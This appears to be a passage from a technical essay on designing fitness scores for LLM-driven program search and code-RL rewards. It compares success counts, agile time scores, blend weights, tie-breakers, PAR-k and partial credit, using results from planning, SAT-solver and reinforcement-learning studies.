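The cap on the score for tasks solved within a second is deliberate. Without it, the logarithm would keep raising the score as times approach zero, and a solution found in a thousandth of a second would score 2.2 with a limit of 300 seconds. A search could then raise its score a lot by saving milliseconds on trivial tasks, where the measured time is mostly noise. The cap also makes the score somewhat less sensitive as candidates improve. Going by Gestrin and Seipp's list, FF needs more than a second for nearly all of the 100 training tasks. A heuristic ten times as fast would solve 46 of them within a second and could not improve its score on those any further.

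The flat region at the other end is a bigger problem, because it covers the tasks that people most want a better candidate to solve. A candidate that just misses the time limit scores zero, the same as one that would need years. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the solver's default setting ran into the 1,800-second limit on 211 problems. Their agent found settings that solved 25 of these. The other 186 count as 1,800 seconds both before and after tuning, so the measured improvement in time leaves out any progress on them.

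The solver may still have got further on the problems it left unsolved. When it stops early, it reports a *gap*, the distance between the best solution found so far and the best that could still exist. Over all 211 problems, the average gap fell from 14.45 to 8.40 percent. Part of that drop comes from the 25 newly solved problems, whose gap is now practically zero, but the gap can also reflect improvements on unsolved problems, which solving time cannot.

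### Measuring partial progress

The gap is one of several measures that can score an unfinished run. In software testing, the distance to satisfying a condition serves the same purpose. Han and colleagues extend it to nested branches by adding two numbers, and the search tries to bring the sum to zero. The first is how many enclosing conditions remain between the input and the branch, counted from the first one that fails. The second is how far the input is from satisfying that failed condition, mapped to the range from 0 to 1 by the formula 1 − 1.001⁻ᵈ, where *d* is the raw distance.

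For example, take a branch that requires *y* = 42 and sits inside a block that requires *x* > 100. An input with *x* = 90 and *y* = 50 fails the outer condition. Its raw distance is 11, because *x* has to reach 101, and its total score is 1.011. With *x* = 101, the input passes the outer condition, misses the inner one by 8 and scores 0.008. Since the scaled distance stays below 1, passing another condition always outweighs getting closer to the current one.

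For programming tasks, the usual measure is the share of tests passed. A program that passes seven of ten tests scores 0.7 instead of zero. This is still a count, with smaller steps, and it still plateaus if the remaining tests all depend on one difficult idea.

Planning has no equally obvious measure of partial progress. A planner could get credit for the share of goals it had reached when time ran out, such as parcels delivered, but in many tasks it has to undo one goal to reach another. The lowest estimate the heuristic gave during the search would be an even worse measure, because the candidate heuristic produces that estimate itself and could score better by returning smaller numbers. Gestrin and Seipp give unsolved tasks zero.

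Even a sound measure of partial progress can favour the wrong candidates, such as settings that only suit short runs. In *Analysis of the Performance of Algorithm Configurators for Search Heuristics*, Hall, Oliveto and Sudholt (2020) extended their 2019 comparison of solving time and partial solutions. They applied it to tuners that choose how often a simple evolutionary algorithm flips each of *n* bits.

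On a problem called Ridge, where the algorithm has to follow a single path to the solution, any tuner that compares solving times does no better than choosing at random if the limit is below about 2.7*n*² steps. The tuner that compares partial solutions finds the best setting with a limit proportional to *n*, which is much lower when *n* is large.

On LeadingOnes, where the score is the number of correct bits before the first wrong one, comparing partial solutions has almost no advantage. Tuners that compare solving times need a limit of at least 0.772*n*² steps, and the tuner that compares partial solutions needs 0.721*n*², only seven percent less. With nearly all shorter limits, the latter again picks the best setting for a run of that length, not for a complete run. The results differ because the same setting is best throughout a run on Ridge, while on LeadingOnes frequent flips help early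 and hurt later. Partial progress is therefore a good guide to the best setting when the first part of a run resembles the rest.

A search can also use partial progress without including it in the score. After every run, including runs that hit the limit, Luo and colleagues' agent reads a profile of the solver's log to decide what to try next. Only a setting whose run completes can become the new best.

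### Choosing the time limit

The time limit sets where the flat region for unsolved tasks begins. A longer limit brings more tasks into the range where the score varies with solving time, but every failure uses more computing time. A longer limit also spreads the same range of scores over more doublings of time, so halving the solving time adds less to the score (0.204 with a limit of 30 seconds, 0.122 with 300 and 0.092 with 1,800).

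The ten tpp tasks show both effects. The table compares FF with the imagined heuristic that is twice as fast, under three limits.

| Limit | Tasks solved: FF / twice as fast | Average score: FF / twice as fast | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s for every task | 6 / 8 | 0.39 / 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 30 s or 1.3 × FF's time | 10 / 10 | 0.41 / 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 300 s for every task | 10 / 10 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.10 |

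The same improvement changes the score most under Gestrin and Seipp's individual time limits. These limits make the score fall steeply with solving time on the quick tasks, and they still give FF enough time to solve the slow ones.

The time limits also tie the score to FF. On the 38 training tasks where the limit is 1.3 times FF's time, FF scores between 0.05 and 0.08. A heuristic somewhat better than FF has plenty of room to improve on these tasks, but one that takes 1.4 times as long as FF scores zero, the same as one that takes a hundred times as long. A search that starts from the blind heuristic therefore gets little guidance from the hard tasks until it comes close to FF's speed on them.

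One reason Gestrin and Seipp give for the 30-second minimum is that it helps heuristics that need long preparation. With the minimum, such a heuristic can solve a task that takes FF two seconds, but its preparation time still lowers its agile score. A heuristic that prepares for ten seconds cannot score more than 0.32 on any task with a 30-second limit, however good its guidance is.

Time limits can also change during a search. Luo and colleagues stop each run at twice the time of the default setting or the best setting so far, whichever is shorter. As the search finds faster settings, it spends less time on poor ones, and the flat region grows. If the best setting needs 100 seconds, one that needs 250 gets the same score as one that never finishes.

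## What changes when a count and a time score are blended?

A success count ignores how fast a candidate solves a task, and the agile score gives almost nothing for a task solved late. A *blended score* is a weighted sum of the two. Gestrin and Seipp score a heuristic by the average, over all training tasks, of

α × (1 if solved, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (agile score).

The *blend weight* α is the share of the score that goes to the success count. The researchers used α = 0.25 in every run, so three quarters of the score depends on speed. They say they favoured speed because many users need fast plans and because faster solving correlates with generalisation.

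For a single task, the blended score is still 1 for a solution found within a second and falls with the logarithm of the solving time. But it reaches α instead of zero at the time limit, then drops to zero beyond it. The weight α is therefore the size of the drop at the time limit, which is 1 for a count and 0 for the agile score.

The value of α matters only when two candidates solve different numbers of tasks. If they solve equally many, the first term is the same for both, and the agile score determines their ranking under any α below 1. In a search that starts from FF, for example, weights of 0.25 and 0.99 rank the candidates identically as long as they all solve the full 100 training tasks. Tasks that neither candidate solves add zero to both terms, so they don't help separate the candidates under any weight.

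### What one more solved task is worth

Solving a task just before the limit adds α to the sum of the task scores. Halving the solving time on another task adds (1 − α) × ln 2/ln *T*, where *T* is the time limit in seconds. Dividing the first by the second shows how many halvings a barely solved task is worth:

α/(1 − α) × log₂ *T*.

With α = 0.25 and a limit of 30 seconds, the result is 1.6 halvings, which is a speed-up by a factor of about three on one other task. With a limit of 192 seconds, the longest in the training set, the result is 2.5 halvings.

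An edit that speeds up a heuristic usually does so on many tasks, which makes a lost task even easier to offset. Suppose a candidate solves 60 tasks with 30-second limits, each in well over a second. A 1.9 percent speed-up on all 60 is enough to outweigh the loss of another task that it used to solve just before the limit.

The table again compares FF with an imagined heuristic that is twice as fast, this time using real solving times from the ten tpp tasks in the planning experiment, to show the trade between speed and solved tasks. FF solves all ten, and the time limits are Gestrin and Seipp's. The last column gives the number of tasks that the faster heuristic could fail, starting with the hardest, and still score higher than FF.

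| α | FF's score | Score at twice the speed | Failures it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (agile score only) | 0.41 | 0.56 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0 |

Giving the count even a quarter of the weight (α = 0.25) makes a large difference compared with using the agile score alone, but doubling the speed still makes up for failing a fifth of the tasks.

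In the extreme case, a heuristic that solves all 100 training tasks just before the time limit scores 0.25, while one that solves 26 within a second and fails the other 74 scores 0.26. Real heuristics are unlikely to differ this much, but a milder case is conceivable. A heuristic that solved only the six easiest tpp tasks, each within a second, would score 0.60 on that domain and beat FF's 0.56.

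A blended score therefore does not determine the number of tasks solved. A score of 0.6 could come from 60 tasks solved within a second, or from 100 solved tasks with an average agile score of 0.47. The best training scores of Gestrin and Seipp's 18 runs range from 0.528 to 0.606. The lowest guarantees only that the heuristic solved at least 53 tasks, and the highest only that it solved at least 61.

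### When an extra solved task always wins

Some people will want a score under which solving more tasks always beats solving fewer, however fast the rival is. The weight this requires follows from the worst case. Suppose candidate A solves *m* + 1 tasks and candidate B solves *m*. A does as badly as possible if it solves every task at the very last moment, which gives it a total of (*m* + 1)α. B does as well as possible if it solves every task within a second, for a total of *m*. A wins even then if (*m* + 1)α > *m*, so the condition is

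α > *m*/(*m* + 1).

The threshold for α rises with the number of tasks, *m*. With 100 tasks, the strongest rival that A can beat on the count solves 99, so α has to exceed 0.99. With 10 tasks, any α above 0.9 is enough.

With α = 0.25, the condition holds only for *m* = 0, that is, against a rival that solves nothing. More generally, the candidate with the higher count is certain to win only if it solves more than 1/α times as many tasks as its rival, or more than four times as many with Gestrin and Seipp's weight.

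### Tie-breakers

A *tie-breaker* is a continuous score with so little weight that it only orders candidates with equal counts. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends one for programs that play in tournaments. The suggested score is

matches won + *w* × (points scored/points possible), with *w* < 1.

The fraction cannot exceed 1, so no number of points makes up for a lost match. The guide warns that if the weight is badly chosen, AlphaEvolve will improve the points while doing worse on the real goal.

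Multiplying Gestrin and Seipp's score by 100/α puts it in the same form: tasks solved + *w* × (average agile score), where *w* = 100(1 − α)/α. With α = 0.25, *w* is 300. The guide's limit of 1 corresponds to an α of about 0.9901. (This is slightly stricter than 0.99 because it allows for a rival with a perfect agile score on all 100 tasks, including the one it failed.)

The planning experiment gives its continuous score 300 times the weight that Google Cloud considers safe. Part of the difference is justified because a faster plan is useful to whoever is waiting for it, whereas points in a lost match are worth nothing in themselves. But the guide's warning also applies to the planning score, because it lets speed outweigh solved tasks.

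Corrêa and colleagues need no weight, since they use agile scores only to break ties. (They write of "minimizing" the agile score, presumably a slip, since higher is better.) They apply this rule once per planning domain, to pick the best of 25 heuristics that a language model wrote independently. A plateau does little harm here, because they don't develop the other heuristics further. Ties were probably common, because in six of their eight domains the average count had levelled off or reached the maximum of 99 training tasks by the time there were 25 candidates.

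If a search puts the count first, a rewrite that makes a heuristic three times as fast but breaks it on one task ranks below its parent, even if the next edit could have repaired the failure. An archive reduces this problem, because the faster heuristic may fall into a different cell and be kept there.

A strict count-first rule is also more sensitive to timing noise. If a candidate needs almost exactly 30 seconds for a task with a 30-second limit, the load on the machine can determine whether it solves the task. Under this rule, the candidate gains or loses a whole task, which no amount of speed on other tasks can offset. With α = 0.25, missing the limit lowers its score by a quarter of a point.

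Tie-breakers also produce very small differences in score. With α = 0.995, halving the solving time on one of 100 tasks with a 30-second limit raises the score by 0.00001. A selection program can compare such numbers, but Google Cloud cautions that a language model may not distinguish them in a prompt, and recommends rescaling scores to a range such as 0 to 100. This problem is probably minor, since hiding the scores from the model barely changed the results in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. Small differences matter more in systems that choose parents with odds proportional to their scores, because the better of two nearly equal candidates has almost no advantage.

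### PAR-*k* is a blend too

Penalised average runtime (PAR-*k*) counts each unsolved task as *k* times the time limit. If all tasks have the same limit *T*, it ranks candidates exactly as a blended score does.

Lower values of PAR-*k* are better, and the worst possible value is *kT*. Dividing by *kT* and subtracting the result from 1 turns it into a score between 0 and 1. An unsolved task then scores 0, and a task solved in *t* seconds scores

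1 − *t*/(*kT*) = (1 − 1/*k*) + (1/*k*) × (1 − *t*/*T*).

The right-hand side is a blend with α = 1 − 1/*k*, in which linear decay takes the place of the agile score.

| Measure | α | Seconds saved elsewhere that offset one barely solved task |
|---|---|---|
| PAR-1 | 0 | 0 |
| PAR-2 | 0.5 | *T* |
| PAR-10 | 0.9 | 9*T* |
| PAR-100 | 0.99 | 99*T* |

*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains PAR-2 with an example that also confirms the formula. There are three tasks and a limit of 100 seconds. The solver needs 80 seconds for the first task and 120 for the second, and it returns nothing for the third. PAR-2 is (80 + 200 + 200)/3 = 160, which converts to a score of 1 − 160/200 = 0.2. In the blend, the first task scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the others score 0, so the average is also 0.2. With PAR-10, both calculations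 give 0.307.

The condition for an extra solved task to always win becomes *k* > *m* + 1. On a set of 100 tasks, the penalty would have to exceed 100 times the limit, far above the usual 2 or 10 times.

The equivalence no longer holds if tasks have different limits. PAR-*k* adds up seconds, so a task with a longer limit counts for more. With Gestrin and Seipp's limits, PAR-*k* would give the hardest training task 6.4 times the weight of a task with a 30-second limit, while their own score gives every task the same weight.

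### PAR-2 as a fitness signal for logic solvers

*AutoSAT* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2024) used PAR-2 to evolve a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. A language model rewrote nine functions of an existing solver, such as the rule for when to abandon a line of search and restart. The aim was to find the combination of functions with the lowest PAR-2 over a set of formulas.

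Their 2025 system, AutoModSAT, uses PAR-2 in two stages. It first tests rewrites of seven functions one at a time on half of the formulas, drops the functions whose rewrites make PAR-2 worse, and typically keeps about four. It then runs a search of 50 evaluations on the full set, replacing the current solver whenever a new one has an equal or lower PAR-2.

To save time, Sun and colleagues used shorter time limits for most sets during the search than the 5,000 seconds of the final evaluation. The blend weight stays at 0.5 whatever the limit, but the number of seconds that a solved formula is worth changes. On one set, the search limit was 800 seconds, so a formula solved just before the limit was worth as much as 800 seconds saved elsewhere. In the final evaluation, it was worth 5,000 seconds.

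In their results, PAR-2 and the success count disagree on a set of 40 formulas about finding a round trip through a graph. CaDiCaL, a modern solver, solved 38.9 of them on average over ten runs, and the older MiniSat solved 37.4, but MiniSat had the better PAR-2, 652 against 931. According to these figures, CaDiCaL's 1.5 additional solutions reduced its penalties by 15,000 seconds, but it spent about 26,000 seconds in total on the formulas it solved, while MiniSat spent hardly any. A penalty factor above about 3.5 would have reversed the order, so PAR-10 would have ranked CaDiCaL higher.

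The penalty factor can change how solver variants rank only when scores are averaged over several tasks. In *DaSAThco*, Chen and Li (2026) name PAR-2 as a possible measure for finding the best solver variant for each formula separately. On a single formula, any penalty factor above 1 gives the same ranking, because a variant that solves the formula beats one that doesn't, and a faster one beats a slower one.

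### Multiplying instead of adding

Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, combine measures by multiplication. They evolve programs that choose small groups of facts about a planning task, from which a planner then computes a heuristic. Larger groups give better guidance but need more memory, so each program's output has to respect fixed limits on size. The score for a task is

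valid × (1 + expansions term + time term),

where *valid* is 1 if the output respects the limits and 0 otherwise. Expansions are the situations that the planner explores. The expansions term falls with their logarithm, from 1 at a hundred to 0 at a million. The time term is the agile formula with a limit of 180 seconds.

Because of the multiplication, output that breaks the limits scores zero, however good it would otherwise be. The bracket contains no reward for solving the task, so this part of the score has α = 0 in the terms used above. A valid output that leaves the task unsolved scores 1, the same as one with which the planner solves the task at the last second after a million expansions. Halving the time adds 0.13, and halving the expansions adds 0.08.

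Phung and colleagues partly compensate for this by using the success count as one axis of their archive, so programs with clearly different counts do not compete for the same cell. They acknowledge a slight mismatch between their training score and the success count they report at the end, and suggest that refining the score could improve results.

Multiplying by a yes-or-no test is safe because the factor can only be 0 or 1. Products and ratios of continuous measures are riskier, and Google Cloud advises against them because they can become extremely sensitive to small changes in the denominator. If the score is accuracy divided by response time, for example, cutting the time from two milliseconds to one doubles the score, so a search will favour candidates that save that millisecond. An advantage of products is that the measures don't need a common scale. Switching from seconds to milliseconds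 divides every score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

Measures need a common scale before they are summed. If one runs from 0 to 1 and another has no upper limit, the second will dominate. Google Cloud suggests dividing each measure by its value for the initial program, so that all start at 1. This does not work for a success count if the initial program solves no tasks. If it solves two, each additional task adds half a point.

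### Unequal weights in systems research

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, applied evolutionary search to ten problems in computer systems, several of which involve a trade-off between quality and speed. In one of them, an algorithm rearranges the rows and columns of a table so that a language model reading it can reuse more of its earlier work. The score is

0.95 × (share of text reused) + 0.05 × 1/(1 + running time).

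The speed term cannot exceed 1, so no speed-up can make up for losing more than 5.3 percentage points of reuse. This limit is a useful compromise between a blend and a tie-breaker, since the search can give up only a little reuse for speed. The evolved algorithm achieved about the same reuse as the published one and ran roughly three times as fast.

Cheng and colleagues also evolved algorithms to spread the work of a large language model evenly over many processors. Their score gave equal weight to evenness and a normalised running time. The best evolved algorithm spread the work as evenly as an unpublished one from a leading AI laboratory and ran 13 times as fast. Since neither search had to sacrifice much quality, these two cases don't show which weights work better when quality and speed really conflict. Cheng and colleagues also say they struggled to decide how to weigh evenness against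 running time.

### Keeping the measures apart

A search can avoid choosing weights, at least for a while, by storing several measures for each candidate. It keeps the *Pareto frontier*, the set of candidates for which no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. AlphaEvolve can maintain such a frontier and also tracks the best program for each measure. GEPA, an open-source system that Cheng and colleagues tested, treats every test case as a separate measure and picks parents from the resulting frontier. A program that does exceptionally well on one unusual case can therefore become a parent even if its average is mediocre.

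A frontier can also keep compromises that no weighted sum would ever rank first. Take three candidates:

| Candidate | Share of tasks solved | Average agile score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 |

B has a higher blended score than A only if α is below 0.40, and a higher one than C only if α is above 0.57. No α satisfies both conditions, so a search that keeps only the candidate with the best blended score will always discard B, even though B is on the frontier along with A and C.

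Gestrin and Seipp use an archive with axes for guidance and speed because they think that a single number "collapses that tradeoff prematurely". The archive also offers some protection against the extreme trades that α = 0.25 permits. A failed task counts as ten times FF's number of evaluations on the guidance axis and as a speed of zero on the speed axis. A heuristic that fails 74 tasks will therefore often land in a different cell from one that solves all 100.

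This protection is incomplete. The bins span the lowest to the highest values seen so far, so one heuristic with an enormous number of evaluations can push most of the others into the same bin.

Keeping the measures separate also has drawbacks. With more measures, more candidates are the best at something, so the search favours each of them less. If each of 100 tasks is a separate measure, a candidate can stay on the frontier just by being the fastest on one task. Google Cloud recommends starting with a single score because it is easier to understand and debug. Someone also still has to choose one program to use at the end.

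### Changing the weight during a run

A search could also start with a low α and raise it over time. Speed would count for a lot at first, while candidates solve few tasks, and by the end the ranking would follow the success count. The archive would have to store each candidate's count and agile score separately so that the search could recompute all the blended scores whenever α changes. The search could not recover programs it had discarded under an earlier α.

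A simpler variant keeps α low throughout the search and then applies Corrêa and colleagues' rule to the programs left in the archive. This requires no additional planner runs, but it can select only from programs that the search kept under the low α.

### Choosing α

The most direct way to set α is to start from a trade that seems just acceptable. Suppose someone would give up one barely solved task in return for halving the solving time on *r* other tasks, but not on fewer. Solving the exchange-rate formula for α gives

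α = *r*/(*r* + log₂ *T*).

| Halvings worth one barely solved task (*r*) | α for *T* = 30 | α for *T* = 300 | α for *T* = 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The trade-off set by α therefore depends on the time limit. Copying α = 0.25 from an experiment with 30-second limits to one with 30-minute limits raises the value of a barely solved task from 1.6 halvings to 3.6.

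Graham and colleagues define preferences over solving times with a gamble, which gives another way to arrive at α. The agile score is zero at the time limit, so a plan found then scores only α. This makes α the lowest chance of an immediate plan that a person would accept in place of a certain plan at the limit. A weight of 0.25 fits someone who would trade a certain plan after 30 seconds for a one-in-four chance of having it now. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that 0.25 is too low to describe what users want.

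A low weight on the count may still be sensible for guiding a search, because getting faster on solved tasks can be a step towards solving harder ones. When it is, a speed-up is worth more to the search than to the user, so it makes sense to use two weights, a lower one to decide which candidates to build on and a higher one, based on the user's preferences, to choose the final program.

Some people may find it easier to compare actual candidates than to answer such questions in the abstract. Cheng and colleagues propose that future systems show researchers pairs of solutions, one faster and one better in some other respect, and infer the weights from their choices. With the three candidates above, someone who prefers A to C must have an α above 0.5, and further pairs would narrow the range. No α can reproduce the choices of someone who prefers B to both A and C, so that person needs a frontier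 or a different formula.

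## Do searches with finer scores find better programs?

A finer score separates candidates that solve the same number of tasks. That could lead a search to better programs, to the same programs sooner, or to programs that do well only on the finer score. A controlled test would run the same search twice and change only the score. The planning experiment doesn't do this, and most of the comparisons that do are from a neighbouring field, the training of language models.

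### The planning experiment

Gestrin and Seipp ran their search 18 times, with 320 iterations per run. They did three runs for each combination of two starting heuristics (blind and FF) and three levels of reasoning by the language models (none, low and medium). The model calls cost about $16, $24 and $33 per run at the three levels, or roughly $440 in total. More reasoning raised the share of programs that worked on the first attempt from 73.0 to 83.4 percent.

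The best training scores ranged from 0.528 to 0.606 for runs that started from blind and from 0.543 to 0.586 for runs that started from FF. New best programs became rarer towards the end of the runs but kept appearing, so longer runs would probably have scored higher.

Gestrin and Seipp then tested the evolved heuristics on the 720 held-out tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. They ran 19 hand-made heuristics in the same greedy search for comparison. The table shows the best evolved heuristic from each starting point and the four strongest hand-made ones.

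| Heuristic | Solved | Out of time | Out of memory during search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best evolved from blind | 368 | 294 | 10 |
| Best evolved from FF | 352 | 309 | 9 |
| Additive heuristic ("add") | 352 | 314 | 4 |
| FF | 350 | 318 | 3 |
| Causal graph ("cg") | 349 | 301 | 20 |
| Pattern databases ("pdbs") | 348 | 74 | 243 |

The remaining tasks, about 50 for each heuristic, mostly failed because the planner ran out of memory while translating them, before it used any heuristic.

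A lead of 16 tasks, or 4.5 percent, is notable because the four best hand-made heuristics are within four tasks of each other after decades of work, and the tasks still unsolved at this level tend to be hard. Some of the evolved heuristics also stay ahead of all the hand-made ones under almost any shorter time limit.

There are two reasons to discount the lead a little. Several of the 19 hand-made heuristics were built for finding the cheapest possible plan, which greedy search doesn't attempt. This matters little for the comparison with add and FF. The other reason is that Gestrin and Seipp chose which evolved heuristics to highlight by their results on the held-out tasks. Somebody who had to choose by training score might have picked a different program. (The highest training score of all belongs to a heuristic that solved far fewer held-out tasks.)

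### Did the blended score help?

The experiment shows that a search with a blended score can beat the best hand-made heuristics. But all 18 runs used α = 0.25, so it can't show how much the blend contributed. A search guided by the success count alone might have failed, or it might have done just as well with the same archive, prompts and models.

The nine runs that started from FF partly answer this question. FF already solves every training task, so the score could rise only through speed. FF's blended score is about 0.52, based on the times that Gestrin and Seipp list. The best run reached 0.586, which is what FF would score if it were about 1.4 times as fast on every task. The time score therefore gave the search a usable signal.

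However, the best heuristic from these nine runs solved only two more held-out tasks than FF. The large improvement came from the blind start, where candidates could gain by solving more tasks as well as by solving them faster. I would not conclude much from this contrast, because the two groups also started from different code, and Gestrin and Seipp attribute the improvement to the greater diversity of the blind runs.

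Phung and colleagues had mixed results in a related planning study, using a score that does not directly reward solving a task. They evolved one heuristic program for each of seven planning domains, with 100 iterations per domain. The evolved programs solved 61 of 210 test tasks, while the best existing method solved 75. The whole deficit comes from one domain, an elevator-scheduling problem called Miconic, where the evolved program solved 4 of 30 tasks and the best existing method solved 20. On the other six domains, the evolved programs solved 57 tasks and the best existing method solved 55.

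Miconic was also the domain where the training score rose most, by 0.484, but the evolved program solved only one more test task there than the simplest patterns, which are close to what the search started from. In the Satellite domain, the score rose by just 0.009, but the evolved program solved 16 test tasks, compared with 5 for the simplest patterns. The training and test tasks come from different collections, so the two measures needn't agree closely. Still, a big improvement in the continuous score evidently didn't predict a big improvement in the number of tasks solved.

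### Partial credit for programs that fail some tests

Researchers who train a language model to program by reinforcement learning can set the reward to 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, or to the share of tests passed. This choice is close to the one between counting solved tasks and scoring them continuously, and researchers can change the reward without changing anything else.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with three models in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained each model for 768 steps on 3,521 programming problems, sampling 16 programs per problem, and tested it on 403 new problems. They used GRPO for all three models and repeated the comparison for one with RLOO, a similar method. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in a single attempt.

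| Model and method | All-or-nothing reward | Share of tests passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | −0.1 |

Three of the four differences are too small to be meaningful, and the fourth favours the coarse reward. The results when a model has 16 attempts at each problem also favour the coarse reward. The first model learned to solve nearly the same problems with either reward. Under GRPO, the two versions agreed on 97 percent of the training problems, and each solved about 50 that the other didn't.

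The finer reward did speed up the start of training for that model. With GRPO, it had a clear early lead that later shrank. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller, probably because the two methods scale rewards differently. Suppose half of the 16 programs pass 40 percent of the tests and the other half pass 50 percent. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so this difference has the same effect as one between 0 and 1. RLOO only subtracts the average reward of the other programs, so the difference has a tenth of the effect that one between 0 and 1 would have.

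Li and colleagues also tried giving more weight to difficult tests, and scoring by the share of tests passed for the first 256 steps before switching to all-or-nothing scoring. Neither version was consistently better than all-or-nothing scoring throughout.

### Why the extra detail didn't help

The share of tests passed was a finer signal. Of the groups of programs with any differences in reward, 77.5 percent contained at least three distinct reward values. Li and colleagues therefore examined which programs the signal favored.

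One experiment used 392 problems for which none of the model's 16 programs was fully correct. An all-or-nothing reward gives the model nothing to learn from in these cases, so partial credit should be most useful here. For each problem, one small training update with the finer reward barely raised the probability of a known correct solution. After a correct program was added to the group, an update with either reward made the known solution noticeably more likely.

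Their explanation is that a program can pass many tests and still be a poor place to start. In one problem, the model has to compute, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells. One program multiplied all the cells together and divided by the cell's own value. The numbers became enormous, and the program passed 84 percent of the tests before running out of time. Another program used the right method but had a bug, and passed fewer tests. Partial credit therefore strengthens the first approach at the expense of the second.

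To see how common this was, Li and colleagues asked a language model to sort the failed programs into those that a small fix could repair and those with the wrong approach. Both kinds occurred in 318 of the 392 problems. In 116 of these, the best-scoring program with the wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring repairable one. The share of tests passed was therefore misleading in about a third of these problems, which is a serious flaw, but it is still a useful score.

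I suspect this is less harmful in an evolutionary search than in training. A training update combines all the programs in a group, so good and bad directions can cancel out. A search builds on one parent at a time, and if it keeps several programs, it can still build on the repairable one later.

Mandal, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fitness Functions for Machine Programming*, point out that a program with a single mistake can produce output that looks nothing like the correct answer. Suppose a program should keep the positive numbers in a list, double them, sort them and reverse the order. If the correct output is 20, 10, 6, 4 and the program lacks only the final step, it returns 4, 6, 10, 20, with every number in the wrong place. Mandal and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate how close a program is to being correct, and used that estimate as the fitness signal.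 Their system found more correct programs than several competing methods while generating fewer candidates. It also differed from those methods in other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to the score alone.

### When partial credit does improve the result

Partial credit can work better if it doesn't treat all tests alike. *Beyond Binary* starts from the observation that most tests are easy. For 53 percent of the training problems, more than 90 percent of the tests were so easy that the untrained model passed each one over 80 percent of the time. The share of tests passed therefore mostly measures success on easy tests.

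*Beyond Binary* (2026) addresses this by dividing each test's weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty, and by giving more weight to tests that few programs pass. Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one. Scored by the share of tests passed, a program that passes only the nine easy tests gets 0.9, and one that passes the hard test and seven easy ones gets 0.8. If the hard test is worth 1 point and the nine easy tests together are also worth 1, the scores become 1 and 1.78, and the second program ranks higher.

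The full reward adds this weighted share to an all-or-nothing reward for passing every test, with a small preference for needing fewer attempts. The table shows results on two of the harder sets of test problems for an 8-billion-parameter model that had up to four attempts per problem.

| Reward during training | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing reward only | 30.64 | 34.68 |
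| The same plus the plain share of tests | 32.00 | 35.75 |
| The same plus the weighted share | 33.07 | 40.44 |

Adding the plain share helped slightly on these two sets, and adding the weighted share helped much more on Codeforces. Used alone, the plain share did worse on both sets than standard GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward. This comparison is the closest to a controlled test of a blended score. For most of the training, fewer than 25 percent of groups gave no signal with the blended score, compared with 60 to 70 percent with standard all-or-nothing rewards. But the plain share alone also reduces ties, so having fewer ties can't be the main reason for the gain.

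Partial credit also helps when some tests are wrong. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports better results with partial credit on three collections of tests, with larger gains on the collection that had not been filtered for invalid tests. Even after filtering, about 10 percent of tests were invalid. If these were spread at random and each problem had ten tests, 65 percent of problems would contain at least one invalid test. A correct program would usually get nothing for those problems under an all-or-nothing reward, but would still average 0.9 across all problems under partial credit. Having fewer invalid tests may partly explain why Li and colleagues found no benefit, since the tests in at least their larger training collection had been checked against correct solutions.

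The starting success rate matters too. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), 1,000 steps of training with a yes-or-no reward raised a model's success rate on mazes from 66.1 to 72.9 percent. On a harder puzzle, FlowFree, the rate rose only from 2.4 to 2.5 percent, because the model solved the puzzle too rarely to learn from its successes.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a training schedule for programming tasks where full success is rare. For the first 100 steps, the model is rewarded for passing individual tests, and after that only for passing all of them. A model trained this way improved faster and more steadily than one given the all-or-nothing reward from the start. Li and colleagues tried nearly the same schedule and found no benefit, but their models could already solve many of the problems.

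Results outside programming are similarly mixed. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), models learned to put parts of a long document back in order. For one model, giving credit only for a perfect order worked about as well as giving partial credit, but for another it worked clearly worse.

*Tev* (2026) studies agents on long, multi-step tasks. Rewarding progress raised the success rate by 4 percentage points over rewarding only the final result, and by more with a larger model. Agents rewarded at every step for how far along they were, rather than for getting further, took longer and more often ran out of room before submitting anything.

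### When a finer score only saves time, or does nothing

A finer score can speed up learning without improving the final result. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a clear example, in which an agent learns to rotate a crystal to a target orientation. Two versions of the agent both get 100 points for reaching the target, but one also gets a reward for each move that depends on the move's direction and size, while the other gets the same penalty for every move. Over five training runs per version, the agent with the constant penalty learned more slowly but ended up just as good.

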